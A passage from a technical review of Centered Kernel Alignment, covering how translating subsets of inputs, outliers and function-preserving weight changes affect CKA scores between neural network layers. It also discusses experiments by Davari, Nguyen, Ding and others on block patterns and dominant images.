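$$\frac{\rho(1-\rho)\,\|\bar x_S-\bar x_R\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\,\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Because $X$ is centered, $\bar x_R$ equals $-\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\bar x_S$, and substituting this produces the formula in the theorem.

### What the factors mean

The numerator of the last expression in the proof is the variance that comes from the gap between the two groups' means, so the fraction is the share of the original layer's total variance that lies between $S$ and the rest. The factor $\sqrt{\gamma}$ appears because CKA divides by the size of the Gram matrix, which is $n\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

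When $S$ is moved far away, the copy effectively varies along only one direction, and an input's position along it depends only on whether the input belongs to $S$. The limit therefore measures how prominent the division between $S$ and the other inputs was in the original. It is at most $\lambda_1/\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$, the normalised weight of the original's first principal component, and it reaches this value when an input's position along that component depends only on whether the input belongs to $S$.

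The factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is close to zero when $S$ is small. Davari and colleagues expect the other factors to be small in practice too, because networks tend to use far fewer effective dimensions than they have neurons, and because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps activations small. The weight decay argument doesn't work, because shrinking all the activations by the same proportion scales $\|\bar x_S\|^2$ and $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ equally, so the change cancels.

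It is also risky to interpret $\rho/(1-\rho)$ without knowing which inputs are in $S$. This factor grows with the size of $S$, but the mean of a larger random subset tends to be closer to zero. If we choose $S$ at random, the two effects cancel exactly on average, and the average limit is $\sqrt{\gamma}/(n-1)$ for a subset of any size. Moving a random half of the inputs therefore gives the same average limit as moving one random input.

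### Moving a single point

Corollary 3 is the special case of the theorem where $S$ contains one input. As stated, this input stays fixed while all the others move, but centering makes that equivalent to moving the one input away from the others.

Consider again 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, with equal variance in every direction. The first factor is $0.001/0.999$, or $1/999$. If the input has a typical norm in the original, the second factor is 1. For the third, the sample's participation ratio is about 91, as before. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximate rule behind this figure, in which reciprocals add: $1/\gamma\approx 1/100+1/1{,}000$. (Their rule has a third term for recordings that capture only some of the neurons, which doesn't apply here.) The limit is then

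$$\frac{1}{999}\times 1\times\sqrt{91}\approx 0.0095.$$

With 10,000 inputs, it would be about 0.001. Davari and colleagues conclude that a single outlier can drastically lower CKA between two sets of representations despite their obvious similarity. This is right for an input that was ordinary in the original representation.

### When the point was already extreme

"One outlier makes CKA collapse" is a tempting summary of Corollary 3, but the formula does not support it in general. For a single input $i$, the limit simplifies to

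$$\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{K_{ii}}{\|K\|_F},$$

where $K$ is the Gram matrix of the original. This is essentially the input's own diagonal entry divided by the size of the whole matrix. If the input was already an outlier in the original, its diagonal entry makes up most of that size and the limit is close to 1. In the same example, the limit depends on the input's original norm as follows:

| Norm in the original, relative to typical | 1 time | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 30 times |
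|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of CKA | 0.0095 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

So if an input starts at 20 times the typical norm and moves farther and farther away in any direction, CKA between the original and the copy approaches 0.95. The score may be much lower along the way. If the input moves through the center of the data and out the other side, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.25 at the center, then rises towards 0.95.

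The limit is the same if the second representation is any other layer over the same inputs instead of a copy of the first. This is because the proof keeps only the terms in $c^2$, which do not depend on where the inputs were in the second representation before the move. Suppose two layers are unrelated and one input has 20 times the typical norm in the first layer and an ordinary norm in the second. Their CKA is about 0.03. Moving that input ever further out in the second layer raises the score to 0.95, although the two layers' representations of the other 999 inputs are still unrelated.

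The theorem therefore covers shared outliers as well as unshared ones. In both cases, the extreme input moves the score towards a value determined by how prominent that input is in the other layer.

### A move that keeps the same classifier

Corollary 4 concerns moves that make no difference to a linear classifier. Suppose that a hyperplane (a flat boundary) separates $S$ from the rest of the inputs, and let $w$ be the direction perpendicular to it. The classifier depends only on each input's dot product with $w$. If we choose $v$ perpendicular to $w$, then

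$$\langle w,x+cv\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle+c\langle w,v\rangle=\langle w,x\rangle.$$

Every input stays on its side of the separating hyperplane, and at the same distance from it, however large $c$ becomes. The margins, which are the gaps between the hyperplane and the nearest inputs, therefore stay the same. The theorem still applies, so CKA still approaches the limit above.

That limit can be close to 1. If the separation between two equally large classes accounts for half of the layer's variance, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 other directions, the participation ratio is about 4, and moving one class infinitely far from the other only lowers CKA to 0.995. With ten equally large classes, each at a single point and all equally far apart, the participation ratio is 9 and moving one class gives a limit of 1/3. The limit is near 0 only when the gap between the moved group and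 the rest accounts for a small share of the original variance.

Researchers disagree about what a low score would mean in such a case. Davari and colleagues argue that two representations are similar in a meaningful way if the same hyperplanes separate them with equal margins, and that CKA misses this. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) similarly argues that a perturbation that preserves linear separability leaves a representation identical for classification. Harvey and Lipshutz show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two representations agree on average over many decoding tasks. Corollary 4 guarantees that the readout is preserved for one task, membership of $S$, which may contribute little to the average.

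The corollary is a good reason not to use CKA to decide whether two layers support the same classifier, but it does not show that CKA fails at comparing their overall geometry. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses CKA only to describe global geometry and warns against treating it as a direct proxy for linear separability or task equivalence.

### What the limit leaves open

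The limit at infinite distance does not specify how far an input has to move before CKA changes much. In the previous section's calculation, which moved one ordinary input among 1,000, CKA was 0.70 when the input reached 10 times the typical norm and 0.12 at 30 times, still far above the limit of 0.0095. Larger groups have to move much less. In the same example, moving a random half of the inputs together by about 0.6 times the typical norm lowers CKA to roughly 0.7.

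Small moves can't do much damage. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to recognise when one language model derives from another, proves that

$$1-\mathrm{CKA}\le 2\varepsilon^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the centered Gram matrix relative to the original matrix. Moving one of the 1,000 inputs to twice the typical norm in a new direction changes the matrix by about 10%, so CKA stays at 0.98 or above.

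The theorem also does not show how often trained networks produce large subset translations. Davari and colleagues point out that such a move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weight vectors are perpendicular to $v$. A network could therefore contain the move without any change in its output, but this does not show that training produces such networks. They regard the dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found as naturally occurring examples. They also write that some of the problematic transformations "are not necessarily encountered in many applications", and that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or on recent work that uses it. They advise particular caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was trained, as with many downloaded pretrained models.

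The proof uses the biased estimator of HSIC. With the unbiased estimator, a single moved input lowers the score more slowly, as in the previous section's table, and the limit does depend on the direction $v$. When a large group moves together, the theorem's formula is a close approximation for both estimators. Using the unbiased HSIC estimator doesn't make the CKA estimate unbiased. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator.

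A nonlinear kernel replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity, and many such kernels are equivalent to mapping the inputs into a different space and taking dot products there. Davari and colleagues conjecture that one could learn a transformation of the activations that acts as a translation in that space, and that the theorem should then hold. This cannot work as it stands for the widely used Gaussian kernel, which maps every input to a vector of length 1. No two of these vectors are more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so $c$ cannot grow without limit.

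The linear result is still relevant to Gaussian kernels with a large bandwidth, the distance over which the kernel treats two inputs as similar. Alvarez proves in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that Gaussian CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. Translating a subset of the data should therefore affect both scores in nearly the same way as long as the bandwidth is much larger than the distances between inputs, including those created by the translation. If the bandwidth is fixed, a large enough translation breaks this condition.

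## Experiments that move points on purpose

The theorem's limit applies to a move of infinite length. In the same 2022 paper, Davari and colleagues measured how far linear CKA falls after finite moves, in both artificial data and a trained network.

### Moving a cloud, a class or a single image

The artificial data consisted of 10,000 points drawn uniformly from a unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from an identical cube centered 1.1 units away along one axis. In a copy of the data, every point in the second cube was moved by the same vector, in a random direction. This preserved the distances between points within each cube and kept the two cubes apart, but linear CKA between the original and the copy quickly fell below 0.2 as the distance of the move increased towards 50 units.

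By the theorem, the limit for these data is about 0.11. Keeping the lower powers of $c$ in the same calculation gives a score of about 0.48 after a move of 5 units and 0.20 after 11. These moves are not long, since a typical point lies about 9 units from the center of its own cube. The score falls quickly because the original gap between the cubes accounts for only about 0.4% of the variance.

CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance between points, or half of it. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, the score did not change, but this robustness is not useful. At that bandwidth, two points at the median distance have a kernel value of $e^{-12.5}$, or about four in a million, so each point in the original cubes counts as similar only to itself. Two unrelated clouds of this kind would also score close to 1. Davari and colleagues also warn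 that such a narrow kernel captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

For the test on a trained network, they used a small convolutional network based on the one in Kornblith and colleagues' matching test. They took the activations of its last hidden layer for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for separating hyperplanes with wide margins. It classified about 91% of the images correctly. They then copied the activations and, in each copy, moved either one whole class or one image by a distance of up to 5,000.

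As in Corollary 4, they moved each class in a direction that crossed none of the hyperplanes. Such a direction always exists if the layer's neurons outnumber the hyperplanes. A single linear classifier could therefore classify more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions. CKA between the versions, averaged over the ten classes, quickly dropped to about 0.

Given a drop that large, differences between classes probably made up a small part of this layer's variance, although they were enough for a classifier to be right 91% of the time. For one of ten equally large classes whose means are equally far apart, the theorem's limit is $B\sqrt{\gamma}/9$, where $B$ is the share of the variance that lies between classes and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 10, a limit of 0.05 would require $B$ to be about 0.14. In the earlier example of ten classes, all of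 the variance was between classes and the limit was 1/3.

Moving one image also reduced CKA to low values, but only when the image was moved very far, as Davari and colleagues acknowledge. If the participation ratio is 10, the activation vector of one image among 10,000 must reach about 56 times the typical norm before CKA falls to between 0.6 and 0.7, and about 180 times before it falls to 0.1. Listing the norms of the activation vectors would make an outlier of this size easy to find.

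In 2026, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* repeated the test that moves one class without crossing the separating hyperplane. CKA again fell as the class moved farther, while a similarity measure based on mappings between the two spaces stayed high. Soares and colleagues perturbed 2% of the data in a related experiment.

Davari and colleagues also multiplied the data from the two cubes by random invertible matrices. They report that CKA dropped to 0 even when the matrix entries had a small mean and a small standard deviation. Because CKA ignores overall scale, the effect depends on the mean relative to the standard deviation. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, CKA should be about 0.71 if the entries have a mean of zero, whatever the standard deviation, and about 0.06 if the mean equals the standard deviation. A nonzero mean adds the same signal to every output neuron, and when the mean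 equals the standard deviation, that signal accounts for about half of the variance. A single dominant direction can therefore cause the drop without any outliers.

### Training a network to have a chosen heatmap

Moving points by hand does not show that a network could produce such activations, so Davari and colleagues trained an already trained network further with a two-part loss. One part penalised outputs that differed from those of the original network, and the other penalised differences between the network's CKA heatmap and a target heatmap they chose. They reduced the weight on the heatmap penalty whenever validation accuracy had fallen by more than a set amount. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images before and after this extra training.

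| Target heatmap | Small convolutional network, linear CKA | Small convolutional network, Gaussian CKA | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% | 85.2% |

Raising the similarity between layers reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Lowering the similarity reduced accuracy by 3.5 points in the vision transformer, more than the "minimal loss of performance" that Davari and colleagues describe. They also trained the small network to produce heatmaps in shapes including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

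They then tried to make wide networks look narrow, using versions of ResNet-34, an image classifier, with two, four and five times the usual number of channels. After 15 more epochs of training, the patterns typical of wide networks had disappeared and the heatmaps looked nearly the same as the ordinary network's. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. A wide network can therefore lose these patterns and still perform about as well.

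The new heatmaps also appeared when the researchers ran the altered ResNets on Patch Camelyon, a set of lymph node scans that look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. So the change cannot depend only on particular CIFAR-10 images, although the networks might also give extreme activations to some of the scans. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small network's average accuracy was 66.0% before the manipulation and between 65.5% and 66.0% after it.

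Similar accuracy is weaker evidence than matching predictions, because two networks that are each right on about 85.5% of the images could still disagree on more than a quarter of them. The penalty on changed outputs makes that much disagreement unlikely here.

Davari and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the last hidden layer in the small network they had trained to make all its layers similar, to see how the optimisation had worked. A group of points from a single class had moved away from the rest. The plot ran from about −40 to 40 along the first component before the extra training, and from about −50 to 150 afterwards. The loss had no term for moving these points, so the subset translation was a result of the optimisation rather than something specified in advance.

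If the same images are extreme in every layer, they are shared outliers and would raise all the scores, as the target required. A modest displacement could be enough. If the group contained 5% of the images and the ordinary images had a participation ratio of 10, the threshold given earlier for aligned outliers would be about 2.5 times the typical norm. The outlier explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the published plot covers only one layer and Davari and colleagues do not report deleting the displaced points and recomputing the heatmap.

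### Newer tests with closer control of the function

In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. At each step, they made a small change to its weights that barely affected its outputs but lowered its CKA with the original network, then corrected the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent. They measured similarity as the highest linear CKA between any layer of the altered network and any layer of the original, using 512 photographs.

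By the end, the weights had changed by only 1.3% in norm. Under CKA, the altered network was less similar to the original than any of seven other trained models, and less similar than an untrained transformer. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, had dropped by less than 1%. Huang and colleagues also checked whether the two networks got the same images right and wrong. On four test sets, this agreement, corrected for chance, stayed near 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The method constrains outputs only on the chosen photographs, so it preserves the network's function approximately and doesn't guarantee that the two networks agree on other inputs.

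Outliers probably don't explain most of this drop. Huang and colleagues also computed a score based on how many nearest neighbours each image has in common between the two networks. Every image counts equally in that score, so a few extreme images can't change it much. It fell to a similar extent, although the procedure never targeted it. A low CKA between two networks with nearly the same function can therefore reflect a reorganisation of the whole representation, and we would need to look at the individual inputs to tell this apart from the effect of a few outliers.

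We can also change a representation without changing the function the network computes. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The network still computes the same output for every input, but the neuron's activations are 100 times larger, and this one neuron may now determine the CKA score.

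In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the network's function can only add, duplicate or scale features in the hidden activations. In their example, networks that compute exactly the same function have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices (computed without centering), while networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones.

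### When the function changes and the score does not

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a layer loses useful information but CKA hardly changes. They deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model with 768 neurons per layer, one after another, starting with the smallest. To measure the damage, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) to tell from the remaining activations whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion.

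A change counted as detectable once the reduced layer was less similar to the original than the same layer in a network trained from a different random seed. CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components had been deleted, leaving about 23 of 768. By then, the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one representation can be rotated onto another, detected the change after about 85% had been deleted, when accuracy was 70%. A weighted version of CCA detected it after about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

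The formula for CKA in terms of principal components explains the difference. If we keep only the $k$ largest components, CKA between the full layer and the reduced one is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the eigenvalues of a layer with 768 neurons fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping only the largest 23 components removes 48% of the variance, but CKA with the original layer is still 0.99. Ding and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of singular values, and Cloos and colleagues measured the squared dependence.

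These results do not mean that CKA is a poor guide to function in general. Ding and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranks representations by the gap between their probe accuracy and that of the best representation. The table shows the rank correlations for BERT; a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| What varied, and what they measured | CKA | Procrustes | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
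| Components deleted and training seed, sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Layer depth and training seed, sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning seed, accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

CKA did worst when the useful information lay in small components and best when the layers came from different depths. On two harder tests with language models, none of the measures had a correlation above 0.25. Ding and colleagues note that they considered only a few model variations and behaviours.

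*ReSi* (2024) tests whether similarity measures track differences between models' predictions and whether they can sort models into groups that the researchers built to be alike. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a study that deleted neurons from image networks and found that CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the change in function better than CCA did.

Shared outliers that determine the largest components can hide changes in all the other inputs in the same way, though Ding and colleagues did not add any outliers.

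Davari and colleagues compared three networks with the same architecture, one trained on CIFAR-10, one trained on the same images with random labels, and one untrained. CKA between their early layers was also high, although the filters looked very different and the features were not equally useful for classification when tested with linear probes. This is probably because early layers preserve much of the geometry of the images, even with random filters. The high scores may accurately describe that geometry, in which case the mistake would be to read them as a measure of how useful the features are.

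### What happens without prompting

In every test that moved CKA while preserving function, the researchers chose the direction of the move or the target score. These tests show that a network's CKA score can change greatly with little loss in performance. They do not measure how often ordinary training produces such cases, so Davari and colleagues' caveat that many applications may never encounter them still applies.

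Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this question from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They trained networks of 64 neurons to remember three bits. Fifty independently trained networks had very similar representations according to CKA, while networks that the researchers had steered away from them were several times further apart. The steered networks also solved the task, but ordinary training did not produce networks like them.

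Theiss and colleagues suggest one reason training might avoid some of them. Under certain conditions, the smallest weights that compute a given function allow only one geometry, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 100 usually makes the weights much larger overall, so a penalty on large weights discourages it. But such a penalty does not rule out extreme activations in practice, since Nguyen and colleagues found images whose activations became extreme during ordinary training.

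Once a network has an unusual representation, further training may not remove it. Huang and colleagues trained their steered recurrent networks for another 8,000 steps on the original task alone, and the CKA distance to the starting network stayed about the same.

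## Block patterns in wide and deep image networks and the images behind them

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues studied how making a network wider or deeper changes what its layers represent. Their heatmaps contained a large bright square that they could not fully explain, and they found the extreme images responsible for it only in a second study, published in 2022. Both studies used ResNets, a family of convolutional image classifiers with residual connections, and mostly trained them on small datasets.

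### Where the block appears

These ResNets have three stages with equal numbers of layers, and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next. To vary depth, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks of 32, 44, 56, 110 and 164 layers at the standard width. To vary width, they took networks of 14, 20, 26 and 38 layers and multiplied the number of channels by 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10. They trained each configuration from ten random starts and computed CKA on the test images. Their heatmaps come from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also trained networks on ImageNet to compare predictions.

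The heatmaps of small networks had only the checkerboard pattern. As the networks grew in either direction, a block structure appeared, mostly in the last two stages. Its size and position differed between random starts, but it was visible in every run that they plotted of one deep and one wide network. Wide networks developed it even without residual connections. (Nguyen and colleagues could not run the same check on deep networks, which perform poorly without those connections.)

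The test accuracies did not suggest a problem. ResNet-164 classified 94.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.5% for ResNet-32. Making ResNet-38 ten times as wide raised its accuracy from 93.8% to 95.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the block arises when a network has a large capacity relative to its training data. When they trained on fewer images, keeping the classes balanced, narrower and shallower networks developed blocks too. On CIFAR-100, networks had to be deeper than on CIFAR-10 before the block appeared, so they added networks of 218 and 224 layers.

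All of these heatmaps use the full test set, however few images the networks were trained on. The same architecture could therefore produce a block or not on the same 10,000 test images. For the outlier explanation, this means that a test image is an outlier only for a network that has learned to respond to it strongly.

### The first principal component

In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues traced the block to a single direction in each layer. Inside the block, the first principal component explained a large fraction of the variance. They also computed the squared cosine between the first components of each pair of layers, and the resulting grid looked much like the CKA heatmap. When they removed the first component from every layer and recomputed CKA, the block nearly disappeared.

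In networks without a block, the first principal components explained little of the variance, the grid of squared cosines did not resemble the heatmap, and removing these components hardly changed the heatmap.

A shared component does not need to explain much more than half of the variance to produce scores like those in the block. Suppose that two layers have the same first component, that it explains half of the variance in each, and that the other half is spread evenly over ten directions that are unrelated between the layers. Then

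$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.5^2/10}\approx 0.91.$$

If the shared component explains 80% of the variance, the score is 0.99. Hundreds of layers can therefore look almost identical in a heatmap even if they share only one direction.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the layers in the block preserve and pass on this component. They also suspected that some of these layers were redundant, and tested this without CKA. They trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the image's class. In networks without a block, probe accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, but inside a block it barely improved. They then deleted residual blocks (the small groups of layers that each residual connection skips over) one at a time from the end of each stage, leaving the residual connections in place. In networks with a block structure, deletions from the middle stage had little effect on test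 accuracy.

The share of ReLU neurons that output zero was about the same inside the block as elsewhere, so each layer was still transforming its input. The activations therefore showed no evidence that the block appeared because its layers had stopped doing anything nonlinear.

Removing a principal component removes one direction from the activations of every image. The result would be the same whether all the images varied moderately along that direction, for example because it separated animals from vehicles, or a few images lay very far out along it. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the individual images.

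### The images along that direction

Nguyen and colleagues presented this next step at a 2021 workshop, before the full paper appeared in 2022. They plotted how far each test image projected onto the first principal component. In networks with a block structure, the distribution had two peaks, and a minority of images had projections orders of magnitude above the median. Nguyen and colleagues call these images dominant datapoints.

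The same images had the largest projections throughout the block, for example at both layer 250 and layer 500 of ResNet-164. This explains why the components matched so well in the 2020 paper. In networks without a block, the distribution had a single peak, and the images at its far end differed from layer to layer.

The dominant images in a network look alike. In one copy of ResNet-164, they all had backgrounds in slightly different shades of blue. In another copy, which differed only in its random initialization, the backgrounds were white. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks on Patch Camelyon, a dataset of lymph node scans, and the dominant images there had clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots.

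Inside the block, these images had much larger activation norms than the median image in the same batch. An image's norm was also highly correlated with its projection on the first component. This correlation is the evidence that the dominant images are aligned, because an image with a large norm in another direction would have a small projection.

The share of dominant images differs between networks. In a random batch of 128 test images, Nguyen and colleagues counted 14 dominant images (about 11%) for a ResNet-38 with ten times the standard width, but only 2 (about 1.6%) for a ResNet-164. A single batch gives only a rough estimate, and a count of 2 in 128 is compatible with a true share between about 0.2% and 5.5%.

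With those shares, we can work out how large the norms would have to be. If a share $f$ of the images lies at a distance $M$ from the rest in one direction, the gap adds $f(1-f)M^2$ to the variance, while the ordinary variation contributes $r^2$, where $r$ is the typical norm. The two are equal when

$$\frac{M}{r}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}}.$$

The dominant images would account for half of the variance at 3.2 times the typical norm in the wide network and about 8 times in the deep one. They would start to control CKA at lower norms. If the ordinary images have a participation ratio of 10, the threshold for aligned outliers is about 1.7 times the typical norm in the wide network and 4.5 times in the deep one. Norms of this size would not look implausible in a list, particularly in the wide network.

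### Images of a single colour

A shared background could be a coincidence, since many images with blue backgrounds show planes or ships and have other features in common. To isolate the colour, Nguyen and colleagues replaced every pixel in an image with a copy of the top left one, which removed the object.

These artificial images produced even larger activations than the dominant images they came from. The copy of ResNet-164 whose dominant images were blue responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, while the copy whose dominant images were white did the opposite. Neither responded strongly to other colours such as green. In a network trained on Patch Camelyon, a solid pink image produced larger activations than the original scan in the layers that formed the block.

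Changing the images changed the activations, which is stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking images. This shows that the background colour is enough to cause the large activations in these networks. The dark spots in the lymph node scans suggest that other simple patterns can also cause large activations.

*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023) offers a reason why a network would learn to respond so strongly to the colour of the sky. Early in training, a network cannot yet tell a bird from a plane, but it can detect a blue background. Most CIFAR-10 images with a bright blue sky show planes, so amplifying the response to blue quickly reduces the loss. It also causes large errors on images of other things in front of a blue sky, so later training reduces the network's reliance on blue.

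To test this, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a solid sky-coloured image to a ResNet-18 at successive points in its training on CIFAR-10. The norm of its features grew rapidly at first and then slowly decayed. In a different convolutional network, trained with a very small learning rate, the norms for inputs of this kind kept growing. They studied optimisation rather than similarity scores, so their results support the account of where the large activations come from, but not the link between those activations and the block.

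### Leaving the images out

To test that link, Nguyen and colleagues ranked the test images by their projections onto the first component of layer 300 in ResNet-164. They then removed the top-ranked images and recomputed the whole heatmap. One layer's ranking was enough because the dominant images are the same throughout the block.

Removing the top 10% of test images eliminated the block in all three copies of ResNet-164, and the first component then explained a much smaller share of the variance. In one copy, removing the top 1% (100 of 10,000 images) had the same effect. For the wide ResNet-38, Nguyen and colleagues showed the heatmap after removing 20% of the images, because 14 dominant images in a batch of 128 is slightly more than 10%. This heatmap differed only modestly from the one with 10% removed. Removing the dominant images also eliminated the blocks in heatmaps that used other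 kernels.

The 10% result needs care because deleting the images with the largest projections shrinks any component, even one to which all images contribute. If the projections are normally distributed, the 10% of images furthest from the center account for about 44% of the component's variance, and the furthest 1% for about 8%. In the example of two layers that share only one component with half of the variance, deleting the furthest 10% would lower CKA from 0.91 to about 0.8, while deleting the furthest 1% would barely change it.

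A block built on such a component would fade but still be visible. In ResNet-164 it vanished, in one case after only 1% of the images were removed. This and the two peaks in the distribution make it very unlikely that ordinary images caused the block. A useful comparison would be to delete a random 10% of the images. This should leave the block in place, since the dominant images would still make up the same share of those remaining.

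As expected, the heatmap also depends on the images used to compute it. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the heatmaps of networks trained on CIFAR-10 using other datasets. The blocks changed little on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, or on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but images collected by the same procedure. The heatmaps of the same networks looked significantly different on Patch Camelyon.

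The outlier explanation fits these results well. CIFAR-100 probably contains blue and white backgrounds about as often as CIFAR-10 does, while a set of tissue scans does not. But this comparison is weaker evidence than the exclusion test, because photographs and tissue scans differ in almost every way.

A block therefore depends on both the network and the test set. Nguyen and colleagues write that the block is "completely determined by the dominant images" and sensitive to how often the relevant pattern occurs in the data. Two researchers could analyse the same network and disagree about whether it has a block because one used a test set with fewer images of blue skies.

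The evidence covers a fairly narrow range of networks. The main exclusion test used three copies of one architecture, and Nguyen and colleagues say their work focuses on large networks trained on relatively small datasets. They chose this setting partly because it is common in medical imaging, where data are expensive.

### Why the unbiased estimator kept the block

Both papers used the unbiased estimator of HSIC, which ignores each image's product with itself. Ignoring those products offers little protection against a group of aligned outliers.

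Judging by the counts from the two networks, the estimator could help only a little here, because it leaves out only the diagonal of the Gram matrix. At a share of 1.6%, a batch of 256 images contains four dominant images on average. Those four fill 16 entries of the matrix with very large values, and only four of these entries lie on the diagonal. For the wide network, an average batch has 28 dominant images, which fill 784 entries, and only 28 of those are on the diagonal.

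With 1.6% of images dominant, about 9% of the batches would contain fewer than two dominant images and therefore no product between two of them. But the method averages HSIC over all batches before it divides, so the batches with several dominant images determine the result.

If the activations of the dominant images had pointed in unrelated directions, their dot products with one another would have been small, and the estimator would have removed most of their effect. The block remained, which is further evidence that these activations were aligned.

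### What the test leaves open about the layers

When a small share of the images was excluded, the block of near-1 scores disappeared from the heatmaps. The networks had not changed, so those scores depended on the excluded images. For most images, therefore, the geometry does change from layer to layer inside the former block, at least in the large components that CKA measures.

Some of those layers may still be redundant. The 2020 paper's evidence for redundancy came from probes and deletions, both of which were measured by classification accuracy, which counts every image equally. Dominant images made up roughly 2% to 11% of the two batches that Nguyen and colleagues counted, so they can't explain why probe accuracy stayed flat across the whole test set. A layer can change the representations of ordinary images without making their classes easier for a probe to predict.

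The block might still be a useful sign of redundancy, even though it comes from so few images. When Nguyen and colleagues compared networks from different random starts, the loss of accuracy after deletions appeared to depend on how large and clear the block was. Spare capacity might cause both the redundancy and the block, by leaving some layers with little effect on the output and by allowing a few images to produce extreme activations, but the 2020 and 2022 papers do not establish this.

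The test also doesn't show whether the network needs its extreme responses. Davari and colleagues rewrote the heatmaps of wide networks and accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, which suggests that the network doesn't need the block pattern. But they did not track the dominant images.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found both large activations and block patterns in other networks, but they only partly resemble the ResNet case. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) report massive activations in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 that grow gradually from layer to layer. Massive activations are extreme compared with those of other neurons. They would produce dominant images, which are extreme compared with other images, only if they were much larger for some images than for others, because centering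 removes whatever is constant across images.

Fahradyan and colleagues also found that massive activations largely stop spreading through a network when the residual connections are removed, but the block structure also appeared in wide networks without such connections. The two phenomena may overlap in ResNets, but we can't assume they are the same.

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) describe blocks of similar layers in vision transformers and cite the 2022 paper on ResNets as an earlier observation of this kind. Instead of CKA, they used the cosine between each token's vectors at two layers, which gives every token the same weight regardless of its norm. A few extreme images therefore could not create a block in such a heatmap, but a large vector common to all tokens could, because the vectors are not centered.

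To test whether the layers in this pattern perform the same computation, Jacobs and colleagues trained a smaller model, which applies a few layers repeatedly, to reproduce the original model's activations at every depth. With only two distinct layers, it recovered 96% of the linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Swapping layers within a block of DINOv2 preserved accuracy, while swapping in a layer from a different block made the model collapse. Unlike the ResNet heatmaps, these results are direct evidence of redundancy in the layers. *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (2026) reports similar blocks, also using cosines, in DINOv2, its successor DINOv3 and a transformer trained with labels.

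*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first principal component of LLaMA2-7B-Chat stays almost the same across layers, and that the top three components largely determine CKA between layers. This resembles the 2020 result for ResNets. In both cases, we would need the projections of individual inputs to know whether many inputs or only a few produce these components.

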